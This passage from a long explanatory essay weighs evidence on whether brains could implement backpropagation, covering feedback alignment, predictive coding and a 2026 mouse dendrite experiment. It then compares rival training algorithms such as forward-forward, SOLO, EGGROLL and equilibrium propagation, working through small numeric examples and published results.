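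### Return connections that don't match

In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues addressed the first objection with a method they called feedback alignment. They replaced the matching return weights with random ones that never changed, and surprisingly, the network still learned.

A network with one hidden unit and no ReLU shows why this can work. The input and the target are both 1, and the weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −0.5. Backpropagation would multiply the error (output minus target) by w₂ to get the hidden unit's error signal. Feedback alignment multiplies it by a fixed number instead, here 1, which even has the wrong sign. The table follows the weights when training takes very small steps:

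| w₁ | w₂ | Output | Loss | Correct error signal for the hidden unit | Signal used by feedback alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.71 | 0.45 | −1.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.21 | −0.18 | −0.65 |
| 1.52 | 0.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first the signal has the wrong sign, so w₁ moves the wrong way and the loss rises. But this makes the hidden unit active, and w₂ learns from that activity. The update to w₂ is always correct because it needs no return connection. The forward weight w₂ adapts to the fixed return weight by becoming positive too, and then the signal has the right sign and the loss falls to zero.

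In a large network the two sets of weights never match exactly, but they don't have to, because a small enough step lowers the loss whenever its direction is less than 90 degrees from that of steepest descent.

Feedback alignment removes the need for an exact copy, but a brain that used it might still need some way to keep the signs of the forward and return weights in agreement. *Brains and backprop* reports that the method matches ordinary backpropagation if the return weights preserve the sign of the gradient and the network rescales its signals. Those conditions come from a follow-up by Qianli Liao and colleagues, who found that the signs of the return weights mattered but their sizes hardly did. Purely random return weights did well on easy tasks, but Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues found in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*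 that they did much worse than backpropagation on harder images.

### Errors as changes in activity

*Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020), which Hinton co-wrote, tried to answer the other objections. It suggested that feedback connections slightly alter a neuron's activity, and that this change, rather than a separate signal, conveys the error.

The two-weight network shows how this works. It had an input of 2, weights of 0.5 and 3, a hidden activity of 1, an output of 3 and a target of 1. Learning would go as follows:

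1. Something nudges the output 1% of the way toward the target, from 3 to 2.98.
2. The return connection, also of strength 3, carries this change of −0.02 back to the hidden unit as −0.06.
3. The hidden unit's activity falls from 1 to 0.94.
4. Each synapse changes by the activity of the sending cell multiplied by the change in the receiving cell. That gives 2 × (−0.06) = −0.12 for the first weight and 1 × (−0.02) = −0.02 for the second.

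These are exactly the changes that gradient descent made with a learning rate of 0.01. A fall in activity represents a negative error, so no neuron has to fire at a negative rate. Each synapse uses only information from the two neurons it joins.

The scheme works only if the feedback leaves the hidden unit's activity unchanged when nothing has nudged the output. Otherwise, the change in activity would not measure the error. Lillicrap and colleagues assume that the connections have already learned to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. In this version, the return weights also still match the forward ones.

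A neuron that uses changes in its activity to represent errors cannot also use them to show that the thing it detects is changing, so separate neurons would have to represent motion, for example. *Brains and backprop* cites some evidence that they do. Certain patients with brain damage can recognize that a car is in one place and later in another, but never see it move.

The objection about spikes is the least serious of the four. A train of spikes gives a noisy estimate of a neuron's firing rate, but gradient descent can still work if the noise averages out. If the noise in a single update is ten times as large as the signal, averaging 10,000 independent updates reduces it to a tenth of the signal. A synapse could measure the change in a receiving cell by comparing the cell's firing rate just before and just after a spike arrives. Experiments have found a similar rule, called spike-timing-dependent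 plasticity, in which the order of spikes in two cells determines whether their synapse grows stronger or weaker. The resemblance is encouraging, but other theories of learning can also explain this rule.

Learning over time is harder to explain. Engineers train recurrent networks by running the backward pass through every earlier time step. To learn this way, a brain would need each neuron to remember its activity at many past moments. Lillicrap and colleagues doubt that the cortex does this. They suspect that synapses keep a fading trace of recent activity, or store it through rapid, temporary changes in strength.

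### Predictive coding

In an older theory, predictive coding, the brain's task is instead to predict its inputs. In the version that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it. Some neurons represent the brain's estimate of what is there, and others represent the difference between predicted and actual activity. The whole network settles into the state with the smallest errors before the synapses change.

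The same idea works for a network that learns to give correct answers. In the two-weight network, let a be the activity of the hidden unit, which is now free to change, and fix the output at its target of 1. The input predicts that a should be 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the hidden unit predicts an output of 3a. The two errors are:

- hidden unit: e₁ = a − 1
- output: e₂ = 1 − 3a

The network settles where ½e₁² + ½e₂² is smallest. At that point its slope is zero, so:

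e₁ = 3 × e₂

The hidden unit's error is the output's error multiplied by the weight between them, as in backpropagation. Here the network reaches this error by settling, without a backward pass. Solving the equations gives a = 0.4, e₁ = −0.6 and e₂ = −0.2. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of the error above it and the activity below it.

| | Backpropagation | Predictive coding | Predictive coding with fixed predictions |
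|---|---|---|---|
| Output error (target minus output) | −2 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Hidden error | −6 | −0.6 | −6 |
| Change to w₁ | −12 | −1.2 | −12 |
| Change to w₂ | −2 | −0.08 | −2 |

The rule for passing errors along is the same in every column, so the errors always have a 3-to-1 ratio. But in ordinary predictive coding the hidden unit has moved from 1 to 0.4, so w₁ changes 15 times as much as w₂, compared with 6 times as much in backpropagation.

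Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, describe two ways to make predictive coding match backpropagation exactly. One is to hold every prediction at its value from the first forward pass, as in the last column. The other is to stop the settling early and use a particular step size. Predictive coding and backpropagation also nearly agree when the network's output is already close to the target. With a target of 2.9 instead of 1, predictive coding would change w₁ by 6.2 times as much as w₂.

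The exact match is hard to defend as biology. Holding the predictions fixed requires storing the forward pass, which brings back the problem of separate phases. The theory also uses the same weight in both directions, and its classical form does not explain how cells would copy it. In 2024 Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argued that the mismatch is an advantage, because a network that lets its activity settle before changing its weights interferes less with what it has already learned. If they are right, it is a mistake to treat the brain as a poor imitation of backpropagation or to look for an exact match.

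### An experiment on mice

For a long time this debate had almost no direct evidence, because nobody knew what error signal to look for. To say whether a neuron should become more or less active, an experimenter has to know how it affects the result, and nobody knows that for a natural skill such as playing the piano. A team in Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT solved the problem by choosing for themselves how each neuron would affect the result. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, a preprint by Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), gives the details.

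The researchers connected eight or ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen and divided the cells at random into two equal groups. Activity in the first group turned the pattern toward a horizontal target, and activity in the second turned it away. If the mouse reached the target within 28 seconds, it got a drop of sugar water. The team set the difficulty so that a mouse would succeed half the time by chance. Six mice trained for 14 days. They succeeded in 63% of trials during the first eight days and 80% during the last six, mainly by quieting the second group.

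The neurons had a long branch, the apical dendrite, that reaches toward the surface of the cortex. Signals from the senses arrive mostly near the cell body, and feedback from other areas mostly at the far end of this branch. According to several earlier theories, the branch receives the teaching signal. If so, the two kinds of signal could arrive in different places, and the brain would not need to handle them in separate phases.

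Francioni and colleagues used a protein that glows when a cell is active to record from both ends of the branch. Activity at one end usually came with activity at the other, so they predicted the strength of the far end's response from the response near the cell body. The difference between the actual and predicted responses showed whether the dendrite was more or less active than expected.

Comparing the two groups of neurons gave a clear test of whether learning signals were broadcast or tailored to each neuron's role. The brain broadcasts some learning signals, such as dopamine, to many cells at once. A broadcast signal would have the same effect on the dendrites of both groups, while tailored signals would have opposite effects on them.

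| | Broadcast signal | Tailored signals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern moving toward the target | Both groups stronger | First group stronger, second weaker | As for tailored signals |
| Pattern moving away from the target | Both groups weaker | First group weaker, second stronger | As for tailored signals |

All six mice showed the opposite pattern. The pattern held when the team looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations, so the dendritic signals did not just reflect activity in the cell body. Before a trial ended, the dendritic signals also contained some information about whether it would succeed, but a program using them predicted the outcome correctly only 57% of the time.

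Learning from a broadcast signal is slow. If thousands of cells vary at once and all receive the same signal, each cell's contribution is hard to separate from the others', and the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells. Signals tailored to each cell avoid this problem, and backpropagation is one way to produce them.

In a second set of mice, the team used light to switch on cells that inhibit the far ends of the dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice did not learn. They succeeded in 51% of trials in the early period and 56% in the late one, neither reliably above chance. Judging by the session counts, this set had four mice.

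### What the mouse signals leave open

The blocking test is hard to interpret because the light also cut the activity of the neurons' cell bodies by about four-fifths. The team recalibrated the task with the light on, so that the mice still started with an even chance of success, but neurons that are mostly silent may learn badly for other reasons. The opposite signals in the first set of mice are stronger evidence, but they were small. The two groups differed by only about 0.15 standard deviations on average.

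The signals also differ from those of backpropagation in that they followed changes in the error, not the error itself. If the pattern stayed 60 degrees from the target for several seconds, backpropagation would produce a large error signal throughout, but the dendrites would show little, because the mouse would be getting neither closer nor farther away. Francioni and colleagues note that their results also fit target propagation, a rival method in which each layer receives a target for its activity instead of a gradient. They can't yet say where the signals come from or whether they change synapses at all. The signals may instead help guide the neurons' activity from moment to moment.

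The experiment also did not show an error passing back through many layers. The recorded neurons controlled the screen directly, so they were like a network's output units, whose errors are easy to find. Widrow and Hoff's single-layer rule could already find errors of that kind. Backpropagation solved the problem of working out errors for hidden units, and nobody has observed a brain doing this for its equivalent of those units.

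The result still gives some support to the view that evolution and engineers arrived at related solutions. Many neuroscientists had doubted that the brain could send tailored signals to individual cells at all, and without such signals it could hardly follow a gradient efficiently. The result does not show which of the post's four cases is true, because backpropagation, target propagation and predictive coding would all produce tailored signals.

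### Models of cortical circuits

With so few observations, much of the case for backpropagation in the brain comes from computer simulations of circuits that could carry it out. In an influential 2018 model by João Sacramento and colleagues, the error forms in the neuron's dendrites. Local inhibitory cells learn to cancel the expected feedback, and whatever remains is the error. In a 2021 model by Alexandre Payeur and colleagues, single spikes carry the ordinary signal and rapid bursts of spikes carry the feedback, so both can travel along the same fibres.

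Max and colleagues object to models that compute errors in dendrites. Such models need inhibitory cells that exactly copy the activity of particular neurons, which is unlikely because real inhibitory cells combine input from many sources. In their simulations, these models also failed to scale beyond two cortical areas. Max and colleagues' own model, published in April 2026, uses separate neurons in the upper layers of the cortex to carry errors. Cells in a deeper layer represent what the brain has detected, and the two populations do not have to match one to one. The connections between areas, including those that skip areas, follow measurements from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys.

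Each representing neuron combines two inputs, an ordinary signal from other areas (u_pred) and an error from nearby cells (u_err). If both stay constant, the voltage of its cell body settles at:

u = (g_rep × u_pred + g_err × u_err) / (g_leak + g_rep + g_err)

The g terms are the strengths of the two inputs and of the leak that pulls the voltage back to zero. For example, with g_rep = 99, g_err = 1, no leak, an ordinary signal of 1 and an error input of −1, the voltage is 0.98. The cell mostly passes on the ordinary signal, and the shift of −0.02 determines the direction in which its synapses change. The shift is much like the nudge in Lillicrap and colleagues' proposal, but it happens continuously, so the circuit needs no separate phases. As the error input becomes very weak compared with the ordinary one, the model's behaviour approaches that of a network trained with backpropagation.

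That condition may be a problem, because a very weak error would be hard to detect among the irregular spikes of real neurons. The model also assumes that a cell simply adds its two inputs, but experiments have found that input to the far end of a dendrite can disproportionately amplify a cell's response. Max and colleagues suggest that both inputs may arrive at the far end and add up there, which they think would fit the mouse results.

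A working simulation shows at most that a brain could do something close to backpropagation. If the model's assumptions about cells are correct, that rules out the first of the post's four cases. Choosing between the models will take more recordings. One test would be to record from the upper layers of the cortex while a mouse learns a task like Harnett's, to see whether separate cells carry the errors before the errors reach the dendrites. A harder test would be to record from neurons that affect the screen only through other neurons, to see whether they too receive signals that match their roles.

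## Whether other learning algorithms can do the same job

Backpropagation trained nearly all the systems that people cite in the argument over general AI, so it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to the algorithm. Comparing it with rival algorithms is one way to find out. If another way of finding weight changes worked as well at the same scale, the successes since 2012 would be evidence for gradients, data and computing power, and backpropagation would be one convenient tool among several. Backpropagation would deserve more of the credit if every rival fell further behind as networks grew.

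### The failures of 2018

Bartunov and colleagues were the first to try brain-inspired algorithms on ImageNet, the photographs on which AlexNet had made its name. Besides feedback alignment, with its fixed random return weights, they tested several forms of target propagation, which works as follows:

1. A forward pass computes the network's output.
2. The correct answer becomes the target for the top layer.
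3. A second set of connections, trained to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above, turns that target into one for the layer below, and so on down.
4. Each layer changes its weights to bring its activity closer to its target.

In the two-weight network, the hidden unit had an activity of 1, which was multiplied by 3 to give an output of 3, and the target was 1. Target propagation reverses the multiplication by dividing the target by 3, so the hidden unit's target is 1/3. Backpropagation instead multiplies the output error by 3. Both methods lower the hidden activity, but by different amounts.

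On handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, some of these methods came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet they did not:

| Method | Best guess wrong | All five best guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, ordinary image network | 63.9% | 40.2% |
| Backpropagation, no shared weights | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| Feedback alignment, no shared weights | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Best form of target propagation, no shared weights | 98.3% | 94.6% |
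| Random guessing | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The networks did poorly even with backpropagation. The better one missed 40% of the images when allowed five guesses per image, while AlexNet had missed about 15% six years earlier. Most of the networks lacked the shared weights of an ordinary image network, because a brain has no known way to copy the strength of one connection to many others. Bartunov and colleagues pointed out that researchers had spent years finding designs, starting weights and optimizers that suit backpropagation, and thought it too early to dismiss target propagation. They could not run one variant of feedback alignment on ImageNet, because its extra connections did not fit into the 16 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor.

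Within months, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) responded by testing return weights with the same signs as the forward weights but not the same sizes. These came close to backpropagation on ImageNet. The failures of 2018 therefore show only that these methods did not work on hard images without further development.

### Forward-forward

Hinton proposed a more radical change in 2022. His forward-forward algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network runs once on real data and once on false data, and each layer tries to tell the two apart by itself. A layer's "goodness" is usually the sum of the squares of its activities, and training makes it high for real data and low for false data. If G₊ and G₋ are the two values and θ is a threshold, the layer's loss is:

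loss = −ln σ(G₊ − θ) − ln σ(θ − G₋), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

To sort pictures into categories, the input includes a label as well as a picture, and a false example is a picture with the wrong label. Suppose a layer has a single ReLU unit with two inputs. One is 1 for the picture, and the other is 1 for the right label and −1 for the wrong one. The weights start at 1 and 0, and the threshold is 1:

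- activity and goodness: 1 in both passes, so the layer cannot yet tell them apart
- gradient from the real example: −1 for the picture's weight and −1 for the label's
- gradient from the false example: 1 for the picture's weight and −1 for the label's
- total: 0 and −2

The entries for the picture cancel because the picture is the same in both passes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the label's weight rises to 0.2. The goodness is then 1.2² = 1.44 for the right label and 0.8² = 0.64 for the wrong one. To classify a new picture, the network tries every label and picks the one with the highest goodness.

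The next layer receives these activities as input, rescaled to a standard length so that it cannot simply reuse the previous layer's goodness. No error passes back from later layers, so each layer can update immediately and then discard its activities. Hinton got an error rate of about 1.4% on handwritten digits, much the same as backpropagation gives with similar networks.

The same independence limits what the layers can learn together. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) notes that the method in effect fits a series of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than one network with many. Useful false examples are also hard to produce, and *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) lists this among the main difficulties. It is easy to put the wrong label on a picture but hard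 to invent a false picture or sentence that a network can learn from.

### Why forward-forward falls behind

Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, measured how well the method performs as models get larger. They trained language models of five sizes using backpropagation, forward-forward, and a simpler local method in which each part of the network makes its own prediction of the next token. The table gives the perplexity for three of the sizes (lower is better).

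| Parameters | Backpropagation | Each part predicts the token | Forward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-forward was 3.7 times worse than backpropagation in the smallest model and 9.2 times worse in the largest. It stopped improving between 51 and 124 million parameters, even though the larger model was also trained on more than twice as much text.

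A second experiment separates two possible causes, the goodness objective and the lack of communication between layers. Wu and colleagues divided a 12-layer image network into blocks and let gradients flow within each block but not between blocks. They kept the goodness objective throughout.

| Blocks | Layers in each | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 53.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 58.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 67.6% |
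| 3 | 4 | 72.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 76.2% |
| 1 | 12 | 78.7% |
| Ordinary backpropagation and objective | 12 | 85.7% |

Letting gradients flow through the whole network closed about 26 points of the 33-point gap between forward-forward and ordinary training. The remaining seven points are associated with the change of objective.

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that when all the layers learn at once, each layer has to keep adjusting to changes in the layer below. The second is that the layers tend to produce similar activities for different inputs. Suppose two pictures produce nearly the same activities at the fifth layer but need different answers. Backpropagation sends back two different errors, which push the activities apart. A forward-forward layer receives only a signal that its goodness was too high or too low, so its corrections for the two pictures are nearly the same.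 In the 12-layer network, the error signals at a typical layer varied in the equivalent of about two independent directions under forward-forward and about 32 under backpropagation.

The proofs behind these explanations need strong assumptions, such as weights that stay near their starting values or are random and independent, so they do not strictly apply to a trained network. The experiment with blocks is better evidence because it changes only how far the gradient can travel.

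Small networks can be trained well without backpropagation. Spyra (2025), in *Beyond Backpropagation*, compared the forward-forward algorithm and two of its successors with carefully tuned backpropagation on small image collections. One successor, Mono-Forward, was more accurate than backpropagation in fully connected networks and used up to 41% less energy and 34% less time. The original forward-forward algorithm was inefficient, and Spyra found that dropping the backward pass does not always save memory.

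### A shared output layer

Local learning did much better when the parts of the network were large and had something in common. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, used it to pretrain language models of up to 2 billion parameters, which they believe nobody had done before with a local method. They divided a 24-layer transformer into two or four modules. One training step runs as follows:

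1. Each module takes the output of the module below as its input, but sends no gradient back to it.
2. A small extra network, called a head, processes the module's output.
3. The readout, or output layer, turns the result into a prediction of the next token.
4. The error in that prediction trains the module and its head, by ordinary backpropagation inside the module.
5. Only the last module's error changes the readout. The other modules use a copy from the step before.

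When training ends, the extra heads are no longer needed.

Earlier methods gave each module its own readout. The shared copy is SOLO's one new idea. In the earlier example, the output weights for "mat", "sofa" and "moon" were 1, 0 and −1, and the correct token was "sofa". Suppose an early module produces 0.5 and its head leaves this number unchanged. The scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which give probabilities of 0.507, 0.307 and 0.186. The error signal for the module is 0.507 − 0.186, or about 0.32. The module gets this signal without waiting for the later layers to finish. It also learns to represent text in the same terms as the last module, because both are read through the same weights.

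All the models trained on 15 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over six standard tests.

| Parameters | Method | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | Backpropagation | 28.04 | 41.5% |
| | SOLO, two modules | 29.05 | 41.5% |
| | SOLO, four modules | 31.19 | 41.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Backpropagation | 21.61 | 45.9% |
| | SOLO, two modules | 22.29 | 45.4% |
| | SOLO, four modules | 23.59 | 45.0% |
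| 2 billion | Backpropagation | 20.93 | 46.1% |
| | SOLO, two modules | 21.57 | 45.8% |
| | SOLO, four modules | 22.21 | 45.3% |

With four modules, the perplexity gap shrank from 11.2% in the smallest model to 6.1% in the largest, but with two it hardly changed, from 3.6% to 3.1%. Sharing the readout accounts for part of the result. When each module had its own readout, the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter model with two modules was 22.73 instead of 22.29. Sharing made no consistent difference for images, where a network chooses among at most 1,000 categories rather than tens of thousands of tokens.

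### What SOLO saves and what it keeps

The practical benefit is that a layer no longer has to wait for the error to travel back through every layer above it. In ordinary training, it must keep its activations until then. The wait matters most when a model is split across several processors in a row, an arrangement called a pipeline. With p processors and M small batches per update, each processor is idle for a fraction (p − 1) / (M + p − 1) of the time. For eight processors and 24 batches, that is 7/31, or about 23%.

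A SOLO module runs its backward pass straight after its forward pass and then frees the memory. On a 96-layer model spread over eight processors, this cut peak memory for activations from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes. The freed memory allowed larger batches, and training ran up to 1.44 times as fast as the best standard pipeline. When Yin and colleagues limited the link between two processors to one gigabit a second, SOLO lost 1.2% of its speed, while the standard pipeline lost 51%.

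These gains depend on the set-up. With two modules, the heads add 11–13% to the computation. SOLO was usually slower than backpropagation when each processor held a full copy of the model, which is a common arrangement for models of this size. The largest savings in memory and time come from a test with eight modules, but the results on quality cover only two and four.

SOLO also keeps most of the backpropagation it seems to replace. With two modules, the gradient still travels back through 12 layers and a head, and with four it travels through six. Going from two modules to four doubled the perplexity gap of the largest model, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls as the blocks get smaller. More modules would also need more heads. In the smallest model, eight modules would increase the computation per token by 89%.

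The scale is also still modest. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest run took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a fifty-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro took. SOLO is good evidence that a language model does not need one unbroken gradient from the last layer to the first, but it provides little evidence about whether one can be trained without backpropagation.

### Guessing the gradient

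Evolution strategies need no chain rule at all. They make many copies of a network, change all the weights of each copy slightly at random, and see which copies do better. The weights then move toward the changes that helped. Written for a loss, the estimate is:

estimated gradient = average over all copies of v × (change in loss) / σ

Here v is the random direction in which a copy's weights moved, and σ is the size of the step.

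In the two-weight network, this method's individual estimates are wrong, but their average is right. The gradient was 12 for the first weight and 2 for the second. Raising both weights in one copy increases the loss at a rate of 12 + 2 = 14, so the estimate is 14 for each weight. Raising the first weight and lowering the second in another copy increases the loss at a rate of 12 − 2 = 10, so the estimates are 10 and −10. The two sets of estimates average to exactly 12 and 2.

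A single copy gives a poor answer, however. The first one put the second weight's entry at 14 instead of 2, because the change in the loss is one number and does not show which weight caused it. With a billion weights, the estimate for each one contains noise from all the others. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the size of the error for d weights and N random directions, assuming that the loss is close to a straight line over such small steps:

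average squared error = (d + 1) / N × (length of the gradient)²

One weight matrix in a large language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. Estimating its gradient from random directions would take 16.8 million of them just to make the error as small as the gradient itself. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient with about as much computation as three forward passes.

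The noise averages out over many updates if each one is small. It also matters less when the model has been pretrained. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues argued in 2023 that the loss of a pretrained model curves strongly in only a few directions, so adjusting the model is easier than its total number of weights would suggest.

### How EGGROLL makes guesses cheap

Earlier researchers had already fine-tuned large language models with evolution strategies, but with only about a hundred copies per update or fewer, because each copy needed its own full set of random changes. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, removed this obstacle with a method called EGGROLL. It builds the random change to a matrix W from two short lists of random numbers, a and b, by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096, that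 takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. When a signal x passes through the changed matrix, the result is:

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b · x)

The first term uses the same matrix W for every copy, so a graphics processor can calculate it for thousands of copies at once. The second term takes very little computation. Processors can also regenerate each other's random numbers from a shared seed, so they need to exchange only the scores. For models with a billion parameters, this method made training over a hundred times as fast as ordinary evolution strategies, and up to 91% as fast as running the model without training it.

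Although each change is now of a very restricted kind, the average of thousands of them is not. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the restriction adds only 0.098% to the squared error for a matrix of this size. EGGROLL therefore greatly reduces the computation needed for each guess, but not the number of guesses.

### Where EGGROLL matched backpropagation

In pretraining, EGGROLL beat backpropagation once, under unusual conditions. Sarkar and colleagues trained a six-layer recurrent network to predict text one character at a time, using only 8-bit whole numbers. Rounding to whole numbers leaves no useful slope, so backpropagation could not have trained this network directly. With 1,048,576 copies of the network, EGGROLL reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation with the same number of layers and the same batch size.

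The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two networks had different architectures and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, which developers of large models abandoned long ago. EGGROLL also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A loss of 3.4 bits is poor for either method. In Gwern's list of what a model has learned at each loss, that result corresponds to learning which words exist and how punctuation works.

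The results in reinforcement learning are better. Here the rival was GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method that relies on backpropagation.

- On an arithmetic puzzle, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same processor and the same time.
- On school mathematics problems, EGGROLL also beat GRPO with a model of 7 billion parameters.
- A 14-billion model rose from 13% to 30% on one competition-level mathematics test and from 7% to 33% on another. There was no comparison, because GRPO needed more memory than the processors had.

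These models were all RWKV-7, a recurrent type that uses little memory per answer. In the puzzle task, EGGROLL could therefore generate 1,024 answers at a time on one processor, compared with 64 for GRPO. With ordinary transformers, the two methods performed about equally.

Evolution strategies suit reinforcement learning because a reward provides no gradient to backpropagate. GRPO, which uses backpropagation, therefore also has to generate many answers to find out which to make more likely. Since both methods depend on trial and error, backpropagation loses part of its advantage.

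Kaya and Hashemi have since improved EGGROLL. The usual version tries each random change in both directions and compares the two scores. Their version tries each change in one direction and compares its score with the average score of the other copies, which halves the squared error for the same number of trials. Given equal time, their version did clearly better in 11 of 14 tests on language models of up to 14 billion parameters, and clearly worse in none. The largest model's score on school mathematics rose from 71.2% to 79.1%.

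All of these reasoning tests, however, started with a model pretrained using backpropagation. The results show that evolution strategies can improve a capable model, but not whether evolution strategies could produce one from scratch.

### Deep networks that settle

Predictive coding, in which a network settles before its weights change, has been hard to scale to deep networks. According to *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025), earlier networks of this kind had matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10 but were less competitive on ImageNet. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, found two reasons why adding layers makes these networks harder to train. The signals shrink or explode as they pass through the layers, as they do in badly designed ordinary networks. The settling also slows down, because the total error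 becomes like a long, narrow valley with steep sides, where steps small enough to avoid overshooting across the valley make very little progress along it.

They dealt with the first problem but not the second. They rescaled the signals at each layer according to the network's width and depth, using a method others had developed for backpropagation. Networks of up to 128 layers then trained reliably, and settings tuned on a small network also worked on a large one, which saves a lot of trial and error.

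The tasks were very easy. The networks classified small grey images of handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy and images of clothing with about 89%. An ordinary network with a single hidden layer does roughly as well on the digits, so the other 127 layers contributed little. The experiment shows that very deep predictive coding networks can be stable, but it doesn't show that they can do tasks that need depth.

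Settling also takes a lot of computation. Innocenti and colleagues used as many settling steps as there were hidden layers, and performance fell when they used only one. Each step passes predictions up and errors down through the whole network, which takes about two thirds as much computation as a full backpropagation update. On an ordinary processor, 128 steps would take about 85 times as much computation as one full update.

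*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports a better result on a harder task, full-size ImageNet images, with a shallower network of ten layers. In equilibrium propagation, the network settles once with its output pushed slightly toward the correct answer and once with it pushed slightly away, and the difference between the two states determines the weight changes. Given five guesses per image, the network missed 13.2% of the images, compared with 12.2% for the same design trained by backpropagation. Both results are better than AlexNet's in 2012. At least one brain-inspired method has therefore nearly closed the gap that Bartunov and colleagues found on ImageNet eight years earlier, though with a different algorithm and a much better network.

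### How the rivals compare

| Method | Signal that changes the weights | Largest scale shown | Gap to backpropagation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-forward | Each layer's goodness on real and false data | Language model, 124 million parameters | Perplexity 258 against 28 | No stored activations, but needs false data |
| SOLO | Each module's own prediction error, through a shared readout | Language model, 2 billion parameters | Perplexity 21.57 against 20.93 with two modules | 11–13% more computation, much less memory |
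| EGGROLL, pretraining | Scores of randomly changed copies | Six-layer character model | Loss 3.40 against 3.58, with a different network | About 180 times the GPU-hours |
| EGGROLL, reinforcement learning | Scores of randomly changed copies | Pretrained model, 14 billion parameters | Level or ahead where compared | Forward passes only, but very many |
| Predictive coding | Local errors after settling | 10 layers on ImageNet, 128 on very easy images | 13.2% errors against 12.2% on ImageNet | Many settling steps per update |

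The methods that come closest to matching backpropagation mostly follow something like its gradient. In a small test model, SOLO's error signals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Private readouts gave 0.52. Kaya and Hashemi averaged 8,192 of EGGROLL's random directions for small pieces of a language model and got a similarity of about 0.98. They also constructed an artificial case in which EGGROLL's average update leads away from the best solution. Forward-forward, which trains each layer on its own objective, does worst. This suggests that following the gradient of the overall loss matters more than the procedure used to find it.

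This favours the weak claim, that general AI will be a neural network trained by gradients. A successor to backpropagation that estimated the same gradient in another way would hardly count against that claim. But no one has yet pretrained a capable language model without any backpropagation.

### Whether the contest is fair

Supporters of rival algorithms can object that existing hardware and software favor backpropagation. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, points out that graphics processors and software such as PyTorch, which computes gradients automatically, made backpropagation practical. He thinks local algorithms may only become competitive on other hardware, such as analog chips, and calls for designing algorithm and hardware together. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this general problem the "hardware lottery". An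 idea can win because it suits existing machines, and its success then encourages companies to build more machines of the same kind.

The objection is most convincing for predictive coding. Settling takes a long series of calculations on a digital chip, but voltages in an analog circuit settle by themselves, so the 128 steps might take little time or energy there. EGGROLL also shows how much a good fit with the hardware can matter. It made evolution strategies, which are decades old, a hundred times faster by rearranging one multiplication to suit graphics processors.

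Hardware cannot explain every gap, though. A faster chip running the same updates would not change forward-forward's perplexity of 258, which measures what the model learned from its text. Innocenti and colleagues argue that the narrow valleys that slow settling would exist on any hardware. Graphics processors were not originally built for backpropagation, and they are good at the matrix multiplications that all of these methods need. SOLO gained its speed on the same processors and with the same kind of network that backpropagation uses.

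Lack of investment may hold rival algorithms back more than the chips do. Thousands of engineers have tuned architectures, optimizers and starting weights for backpropagation, and every comparison above uses some of their work. Nobody knows how well a rival would do after similar effort. Nobody has funded a fair test, which would train networks designed for each method on the same data, with the same budget for tuning, at several sizes up to many billions of parameters.

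## Whether networks trained this way can keep learning

Comparisons between backpropagation and its rivals usually cover only the training period. Nearly all deployed systems stop learning in their weights after that period, because developers freeze the weights before release. People learn throughout their lives, and many researchers think general AI will have to do the same. They call this continual learning, which means learning from new experience indefinitely without losing old skills or the ability to learn. Sutton and Javed have built their research programme around it.

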